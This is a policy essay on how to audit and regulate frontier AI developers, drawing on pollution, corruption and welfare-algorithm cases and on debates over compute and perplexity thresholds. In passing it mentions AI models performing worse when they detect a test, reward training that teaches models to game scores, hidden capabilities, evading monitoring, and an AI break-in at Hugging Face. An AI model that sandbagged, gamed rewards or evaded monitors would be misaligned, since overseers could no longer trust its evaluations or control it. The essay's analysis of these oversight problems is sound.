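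The companies' one good argument for caution is that every auditor with access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Auditors could work only on the company's own machines, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, but they would then depend on the company for the tools they use to examine it.

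### When the public sees the verdict but not the evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an auditor can learn a lot about a company, though little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A large speedup could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic shared data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff.

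According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the redactions make the public rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

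Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to speed up too, and so increase the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

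The argument is reasonable, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could make it too, and the public can't tell whether a given company is doing so. The argument also justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors, so a second evaluator or a government office could still examine it in confidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

This case shows why someone outside an AI company should see its private evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. There it called a speed-up above 2 plausible, although it also said that its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a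 factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public wording resembles the Gujarat readings that sat just below the legal limit. This doesn't show dishonesty, since Anthropic's estimate was uncertain and the company gave METR the figures that revealed the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

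The newer agreement for METR's six embedded staff, which is separate from this assessment, gives Anthropic less control. The company cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, and can demand only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. If Anthropic has the last word in these disputes, METR's main remedy is to complain, which it may not want to do too often. An independent referee who can read the disputed text could decide each case instead, much as judges sometimes read secret documents in private.

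### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

The backchecks in Gujarat worked because people agree on how to measure pollution. The colleges retested the same outlets within days of the audit, using the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. If the two readings were far apart, the researchers could reduce the auditor's pay without much argument about what the figures meant.

There is no agreed way to measure some of the worst AI risks. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, argues that these include the risk that powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to pass the tests. Cotra also writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are usually too vague for an auditor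 to prove or disprove.

Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire if accuracy is judged by whether they agree with each other. Two competent, honest auditors might look at the same evidence and put the chance of a disaster at 1% and 10%. Each would have a reason to guess the other's estimate and move their own towards it. An auditor who saw a danger that everyone else had missed would lose money for reporting it.

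Cotra thinks evaluators should at this stage act more like scientists than accountants, investigating open questions and publishing as much evidence as they can. Outside experts could then judge both the evaluators and the companies, and a company would find it harder to avoid scrutiny by choosing a friendly reviewer. Her proposal replaces the backcheck with criticism from other researchers. Such criticism is the best available check on difficult judgements, but heavy redactions like Anthropic's would prevent it from working.

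Answering other questions about AI is much more like measuring pollution. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a test it claims to have run, how the model scored, and whether staff fixed a known weakness. A second evaluator could repeat a random 20% of the tests on a saved copy of the same model, with the same settings. Large differences in the results would need an explanation, even if people still disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

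Many everyday AI systems also have outcomes that can be counted, so the Gujarat reform could work quite well for them. Suppose a health ministry uses software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. An auditor tests it on X-rays from 200 patients known to have the disease and reports that it missed 5% of them. A university then repeats the test with 200 other patients from the same hospitals and finds that it missed 12%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times, so the ministry would have good reason to question the audit. A country could run these checks without experts on the most advanced models.

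The other big difference is the number of auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked for the factories, so the researchers could assign them at random and the state could manage without a few. Anthropic has only one evaluator with its highest level of access. A regulator can't assign auditors at random when there is only one, and can't credibly threaten to disqualify it. Until there are more, a regulator could assign people instead of organisations, building each team from several institutions and changing some of its members every year.

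### How much assurance does an audit give?

Two organisations can both say they have audited a company even if one spent a week reading documents and the other spent a year inside it. Accountants deal with this by stating how much assurance they offer. They give "reasonable assurance" after detailed testing and only "limited assurance" after a shorter review that relies mostly on questions and comparisons.

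Miles Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This difference is especially important where trust is low, because an audit that assumes cooperation can find honest mistakes but may find nothing at a company that is hiding something. METR said of one of its own reviews in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

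The White House accord does not specify a level of assurance, so a short review and a long investigation could both meet the December deadline. The companies could make their audits more informative by publishing four facts about each one: how long it took, what the auditor asked for but did not get, whether the auditor repeated any of the company's tests, and who could change the report. Publishing these facts would not reveal trade secrets, and it would let a regulator notice if companies gradually moved to cheaper, shallower audits.

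### Licences, certificates and state evaluators

Governments could also license private auditors. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and companies must buy supervision from a licensed private regulator. Competition could attract specialists whom a government could not afford to hire. But companies would choose among the licensed regulators, and the most lenient one might win the most business, as in Gujarat. The government could withdraw that regulator's licence if it noticed the problem in time. It might notice too many faulty loan decisions, but it might not discover that a regulator had failed to guard against a rare catastrophe until the catastrophe happened.

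The United States took a partial step towards this in financial auditing. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The reason may be political, since companies and their auditors benefit from the existing system and the public rarely notices it.

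Certification gives buyers a simple signal instead of a long report. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify AI systems on both their test scores and what happens when people use them. A model that does well in a laboratory can still harm patients if nurses misunderstand its output. They also argue that legal minimum standards give companies no reason to exceed them, whereas a respected certificate could help a safer product sell. There is room for such a signal because, in a 2025 Pew survey they cite, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

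A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and those checks failed badly in the case of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone. European rules now require certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits. A certificate for AI would also have to expire quickly, because a developer can change a model overnight and users may put it to uses that nobody tested.

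The state can also test models itself. A public evaluator does not need to please a client, and it can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private auditor would never see. The British and American testing bodies work this way, but companies decide whether to cooperate. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that, under a framework that followed a presidential order in June 2026, American developers can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release. State evaluators also answer to the government. The White House ordered the American centre to stop publishing its assessments, which shows that a government can silence an evaluator at least as easily as a company can.

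A country with little trust in its institutions should not rely on a single evaluator, whoever employs it, because a company, a ministry or a university can each be bought or pressured. It is harder to corrupt two of them in the same direction. A public body could assign a licensed private auditor by lottery and pay it from a pooled fund, while a second evaluator, paid from a different source, repeated a random share of the auditor's tests. If people suspect that officials rig the choice of auditor, the body could hold the lottery in public. If companies and the government both control the country's own experts, an institute abroad could repeat the tests.

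Honest audits make a developer safer only if someone acts on the results. Factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution because an honest report went to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Under the White House accord, an honest report goes to a committee of the company's own board. The committee may well act on it, especially if its members fear lawsuits or a scandal, but the public may never learn there was a problem. Requiring auditors to send serious findings to a regulator at the same time would change that, though the regulator would have to decide which findings deserved a penalty.

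## Should a distrusted regulator have less freedom to decide?

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose whom to inspect, what counts as a breach and what penalty follows. Where people distrust the regulator, they will suspect whoever makes these choices. An inspector with discretion who hears that a developer has just dismissed its safety team can inspect that developer first. But the inspector can also stay away from a company in return for a bribe, or inspect only the competitors of a minister's friend. A fixed rule prevents these favours but also stops good inspectors from using what they know.

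Field studies of factories, village roads and air monitors suggest that officials need freedom for some of these decisions much more than for others.

### What inspectors know

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what happens when a regulator inspects more often but can't choose where the extra inspections go. They worked with the pollution control board in Gujarat, as in their experiment on outside auditors. The board doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of factories and had to assign the extra visits at random. Factories in this group were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution limits, but their compliance rose only slightly.

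According to Duflo and colleagues, the extra visits did not make the board more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the legal standard. These were the factories it usually punished. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost factories about half as much as an ordinary one.

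When the board chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received less than one. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the board knew little about how much each factory polluted.

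The threefold advantage describes only one regulator, and it is less certain than the experimental result because it comes from a model fitted to the experiment. If a chosen inspection controls three times as much pollution as a random one, officials could take bribes on up to two-thirds of their chosen inspections before a lottery did better, assuming a bribed inspection achieves nothing. The real limit is probably lower, because the dirtiest factories would pay the most to avoid a visit.

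This result is compatible with the audit experiment, in which random assignment was part of a successful reform, because the two lotteries decided different things. In the audit experiment, the lottery decided who would check a factory, which stopped factories from picking a lenient auditor. In this case it decided which factory to check, so the choice made no use of what the inspectors knew.

### When everyone expects an audit

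In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, were told before construction that government auditors would certainly check the project, while the chance elsewhere was about 4%. Olken also tested public participation by having some villages distribute hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials explained their spending. Some also distributed anonymous comment forms.

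To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Olken's team also checked local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what officials said they had spent. Without a guaranteed audit, about 28% of the money was missing. Guaranteeing an audit cut this by about eight percentage points.

The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little effect on total theft. Less money went missing from wages, which villagers could check for themselves, but the amount missing from building materials did not fall. The comment forms seemed to help only where schools, rather than village officials, distributed them.

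As a side effect of the audits, project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, probably because this was harder for an auditor to question than missing gravel. People under a strict check on one kind of behaviour may switch to another.

More monitoring worked in Indonesia, probably because the chance of an audit rose from almost zero to certainty and the auditors' findings went to a public village meeting. It achieved little in Gujarat, probably because the board rarely punished anyone except extreme polluters, so an ordinary factory had little to fear from an extra visit. An AI regulator that doubles its inspections but cannot impose moderate penalties should expect a result closer to Gujarat's.

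### When machines measure and formulas punish

Officials can also falsify measurements. In China, local officials had reason to report clean air because their superiors judged them partly on air quality. From 2012 the national government replaced manual reporting with monitors that sent readings automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues compared readings just before and after 654 changeovers. Reported levels of PM10, a type of fine dust, immediately rose 35% and stayed higher. People also searched online more often for masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably led some to protect themselves too little.

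The study shows that automation made the reports more accurate, but it doesn't show that automation made the air cleaner. Officials could still tamper with the equipment. In Xi'an, several went to prison for stuffing cotton yarn into air monitors to lower the readings.

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025), by Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment with 317 factories in Surat, a city in Gujarat. All the factories had monitors that measured their dust emissions continuously. About half, chosen at random, joined a market in which they needed a permit for each kilogram they emitted and could trade permits. A factory that emitted more than its permits allowed lost money from a deposit, at a rate fixed in advance. The other factories remained under the old limits, which inspectors enforced at their discretion.

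Factories in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, while the others met their limits only 66% of the time. The market factories also emitted 20% to 30% less, and the market cut the cost of reaching a given pollution level by an estimated 11%. Both groups had monitors, so better measurement alone can't explain the difference. The experiment does not separate the effect of trading from that of the automatic penalty. Researchers also helped to design and run the system.

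The two Gujarat experiments involved the same pollution control board, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. The board was good at guessing which factories were dirty, but it punished only the most extreme polluters. A regulator like this should remain free to choose where to inspect, but have much less freedom over how to measure and how much to fine for an ordinary breach.

The comparison applies only partly to AI, because no monitor can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so a fixed rule for AI has to use some other number.

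### Counting operations

California's SB 53 uses the number of computing operations that went into training, with its threshold at 10^26.

An outsider can roughly check this number. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, takes about 29 days to reach 10^26. Someone who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can therefore tell whether a model is probably far above or far below the threshold. It is much harder to tell 0.9 × 10^26 from 1.1 × 10^26, or to know whether the chips were training that model or serving customers.

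A company that can train efficiently can easily stay under the threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in unregulated. Pho (2026) had already pointed out in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. The law's definition did not change as Anthropic's algorithms improved, and there is no sign that the company kept its models small to escape the law.

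"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A law can largely avoid this by also keeping a revenue test, as SB 53 does for its risk assessments.

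The new threshold would also become outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in about 27 months. If AI is now speeding up research, the threshold could become obsolete sooner. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

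### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and keep them in place until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

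Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company's early model GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and that a recent model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

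Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman added that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". A fixed number would therefore trigger the decision, but someone with discretion would still make it, and they did not say who. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan also did not specify the milestone or who would verify it.

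Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The most serious is that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems or completing tasks, which can greatly increase its abilities without changing its pretraining score.

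IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 were released less than a year apart, so the same perplexity can correspond to a very different level of capability within months.

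Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate the score by changing how they train a model or how the test is formatted. The measure has been reliable until now partly because developers wanted the lowest possible score. Under a limit, a developer would benefit from making its model look worse than it is, for instance by leaving any text that resembles the test out of its training data.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a developer trains a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If the test text contained a Z, the model would give that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but subtler versions might look like ordinary design choices, such as a new way of dividing words into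 tokens. To catch those, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the developer had hidden.

OpenAI measured the current figures on its own private code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that nobody else can verify them. Nobody can directly compare the two companies' numbers either, because each used its own test material. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all developers.

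Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to get a high score instead of doing what people want. The village officials in Indonesia adapted in a similar way when they stole less but hired more relatives.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they do not show that a limit would be useless. Larsen and colleagues agree with much of the criticism and still support the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think the limit would give people more time and would be harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe. They also warn that companies could keep developing better training methods during a pause and then catch up very quickly when it ended.

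Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the omission of later training, so the dispute is mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. Both companies would have to obey the limit, so a regulator should not let either choose the measure.

### Judging what a model can do

The alternative is to test a finished model and judge whether it is dangerous. Kaplan wants to combine capability scores with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors who work inside companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor.

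Capability tests come much closer to what people care about. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is a threat no matter how many operations its training took. They also cover the effects of reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure.

An outsider can repeat a test on a released model, but needs the company's permission to test one before release. Two evaluators may still get different results because one tried harder. A company that wants a low score can hire testers who stop after a day. A model may also perform worse when it detects a test.

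Individual tests also go out of date. Pachocki points out that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely solved by the time of GPT-4. Evaluators can replace a test without waiting for a new law, so testing adapts faster than a statutory threshold. But an official who can choose the tests and interpret the results can also treat similar companies differently. The official might approve one company's model with a score of 140 and refuse a rival's with 138, either for a sound technical reason or for a personal one.

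A fixed number leaves less room for this kind of favouritism, but companies can still influence which number lawmakers choose, and they need to do so only once.

### Combining rules and judgement

A regulator can use a fixed threshold to decide which models to examine, then have people draw the conclusions from each examination. An unnecessary examination does far less harm than an unnecessary ban, so the threshold can be fairly low. The law can also require an examination when a model meets any one of several triggers, such as training operations, perplexity and a capability score, so that a developer would have to avoid all of them to escape examination.

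The EU AI Act already works partly in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the strictest category. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. This gives officials flexibility that SB 53 lacks, but it also gives them a chance to play favourites. If the Commission published a short reason for every exemption and addition, with trade secrets removed, competitors and researchers could compare similar cases.

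**Random selection** can show whether officials use their discretion well. The imaginary authority from an earlier section, whose 12 officials can examine 120 AI systems a year, could let them choose 96 and draw the other 24 by lottery. If chosen inspections are three times as effective as random ones, as in Gujarat, this would reduce the inspections' total effect by about 13%, but the authority would learn how common breaches are among systems that nobody suspected. If inspectors find breaches in a quarter of the random cases and a quarter of the chosen ones, their choices are no better than random selection at finding them. They may have poor information or be protecting someone. With only 24 random cases a year, the authority would need several years of results to draw a firm conclusion.

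Brazil has used lotteries on a large scale. From 2003, its federal government held public draws to choose which municipalities to audit for corruption. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that an audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by about 8%. The draws also made it harder for a mayor to claim that the government had targeted a political opponent.

**Public logs** make it harder for officials or companies to rewrite the record. Internet security already uses them. Specialised companies issue certificates that confirm a website's identity, and the makers of browsers such as Google's Chrome expect them to list each certificate in a public log. Cryptography makes it easy to detect later changes or deletions. In 2015 such a log revealed that a subsidiary of Symantec, a large security company, had issued certificates for Google's website without Google's permission.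 Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

An AI log could record the date of each inspection, exemption and penalty. It could also include a digital fingerprint of each model that auditors tested, so that anyone with a copy of the model could confirm that the company had released the same version. The log would not show whether the test was any good. A missing entry should count as a breach, because otherwise a company could hide a bad result by not filing it. Similarly, when a monitor stops working at an American power plant that trades pollution permits, regulators fill the gap with a high estimate, so the plant has little to gain from a broken monitor.

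The evidence for these designs varies a great deal, and almost none of it comes from AI.

| Design | Evidence from other fields | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors choose their targets | Experiment and simulations in Gujarat | Common, but nobody seems to have measured the effect |
| Certain, announced audits | Experiment in Indonesia | California is considering compulsory audits |
| Automatic measurement | Before-and-after study in China | No equivalent for dangerous abilities |
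| Penalties set by formula | Experiment in Surat, combined with trading | Untested |
| Fixed trigger for closer examination | No field experiment among these studies | In force in the EU, but its effect is unmeasured |
| Random selection of targets | Study of Brazil's audit lotteries | Apparently untested |
| Tamper-evident public log | Long use for website certificates | Apparently untested |
| Published reasons for exceptions | No field experiment among these studies | Apparently untested |

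California may try several mixed designs. In November 2026, a group of experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended compulsory testing by licensed auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them. The group would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That would give the state a number related to one of Kaplan's main concerns, although companies could dispute which work counts as automated.

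Another recommendation would give officials broad discretion to order a company to shut down a model at once if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the limits on this power. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The company could challenge the order in court, and the state would have to review the case afterwards for lessons. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

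No fixed threshold could replace the power to shut down a model in an emergency, because nobody can list every emergency in advance. But in a divided country, many people would assume that a governor who shut down a famous company's model did so for political reasons. The law could let officials act immediately but require them to publish their evidence within a few days, except for details that would help an attacker. The order would end after two weeks unless a judge extended it.

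## Who can enforce the rules when the regulator does not act?

An official who can choose which cases to open can choose to open none. The rule can still bind a company if someone else, such as a customer, an employee, a state auditor or another government, can start a case. Outsiders have stopped several unlawful automated systems that the responsible officials defended or ignored, but they have been much more successful against visible harms than hidden ones.

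### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. With a "fire alarm", they set up procedures that let citizens and organised groups challenge the agency, and they step in when someone complains.

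McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on work that nobody objects to, and it misses any violation outside its sample. Complainants do much of the work of finding a problem, and they are grateful to the legislator who fixes it. A legislature that rarely inspects agencies may therefore still be supervising them.

A regulator can inspect companies itself or rely on other people to report breaches, which is known as fire-alarm oversight. Fire-alarm oversight needs people who notice the breach, a safe way for them to report it, and a body that must respond. New York City's hiring law lacked much of this, since applicants rarely knew that software had scored them and most of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the department responsible for enforcement. The body also needs some reason to believe the complaint. Lupia and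 McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, showed that legislators can learn from other people's reports under certain conditions, for example if lying carries a penalty. Without a penalty, a company could file false complaints to harass a competitor.

Regulators' duty to respond to complaints varies widely, even within EU law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can go to court if the authority tells them nothing about their complaint for three months. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but gives them no comparable right to an answer.

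### A court that counted secrecy against the state

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined data such as work, benefits, debt and housing records, and flagged people for investigation. Those people usually did not know this, so they could hardly complain. A group of civil society organisations sued the state instead.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk, so the court could not check whether it discriminated. The court held that a law permitting such a serious intrusion had to include enough transparency and safeguards for others to verify the system, and it did not require the organisations to prove discrimination. The government did not appeal, and it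 stopped using SyRI.

This approach suits AI well, because a body that hides its model does not benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. But the law had been in force since 2014, and the ruling covered only one system. Parliament later passed a broader data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". Human rights claims also work mainly against governments, so a similar case against a private developer would need a different legal basis.

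### Australia's ignored alarms

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly through the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits, the scheme spread the money over 26 fortnights, so they appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming to be unemployed. They then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

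In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in five cases that this method could not prove a debt. An appeal could have set a public precedent, but the government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The same year a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme but had no power to order this. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7bn from more than 400,000 people.

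A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the plan as early as 2014. It also found that they had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The commission was set up only because the government changed in 2022. An inquiry like this can discover far more than a complainant can, but it often depends on politics and comes after the harm is done.

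Parliaments can also punish ministers in a way that courts can't. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry into a scandal in which officials, partly guided by a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. State audit offices can investigate without waiting for a scandal. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the ministries it inspected, examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

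### Private lawsuits in Illinois

Illinois lets ordinary people enforce its biometric privacy law by suing, a power many states reserve for an attorney general. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people can sue without proving any further harm.

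Facebook agreed to pay $650m to settle a lawsuit over its software for recognising faces in photos, and Google later agreed to pay $100m in a similar case. In 2021 Facebook said it would shut down the feature and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It gave other reasons, including public concern and unclear rules, but the lawsuit had probably made the feature less attractive to the company.

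Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and no attorney general brought a case under it until 2022. That case ended in a $1.4bn settlement with Facebook's owner, Meta. A public enforcer can win more money than private claimants, but nobody else can act while it does nothing.

Private lawsuits can also go too far. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that every scan counted as a separate violation. The fast-food chain White Castle, which had scanned the fingerprints of up to 9,500 employees whenever they looked at their pay records, estimated that it could owe more than $17bn. The court suggested that the legislature reconsider the law. In August 2024 an amendment limited each person to one payment for repeated scans of the same kind. At $5,000 each, 9,500 employees could now claim at most $47.5m. The change helped companies but is hard to call capture, since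 a $17bn penalty for fingerprint scans would have served no obvious public purpose.

The Illinois law works largely because a breach is easy to prove, since the company either has a signed consent form or doesn't. Bias in a hiring algorithm is harder to prove, because a rejected applicant needs data on many other applicants, which only the employer or the software company has. A skipped risk assessment is even harder to challenge in court, because it may injure nobody until there is a disaster, and US federal courts generally hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury. Lawyers who work for a share of the payout also prefer cases with many similar claimants, and companies can block some of these cases by making customers and employees agree to private arbitration.

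### What protects an insider?

Employees are most likely to know that a company skipped a test or lied about one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk.

The law also forbids retaliation, but only against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but the court can award only an injunction and legal fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). A safety researcher fired illegally might get the job back but would receive no back pay under this law.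 California's general whistleblower law allows damages, but it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct and may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

The EU AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 that lets people report anonymously and exchange encrypted messages with officials. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has formally protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Neither the EU nor California seems to have published any figures on the use of their reporting channels. California's attorney general must produce annual figures on employee reports starting on 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen.

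Other fields provide better evidence on rewards. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. One difference is that health care companies often bill the government, and a person who reveals fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also shows why people stay silent, since in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

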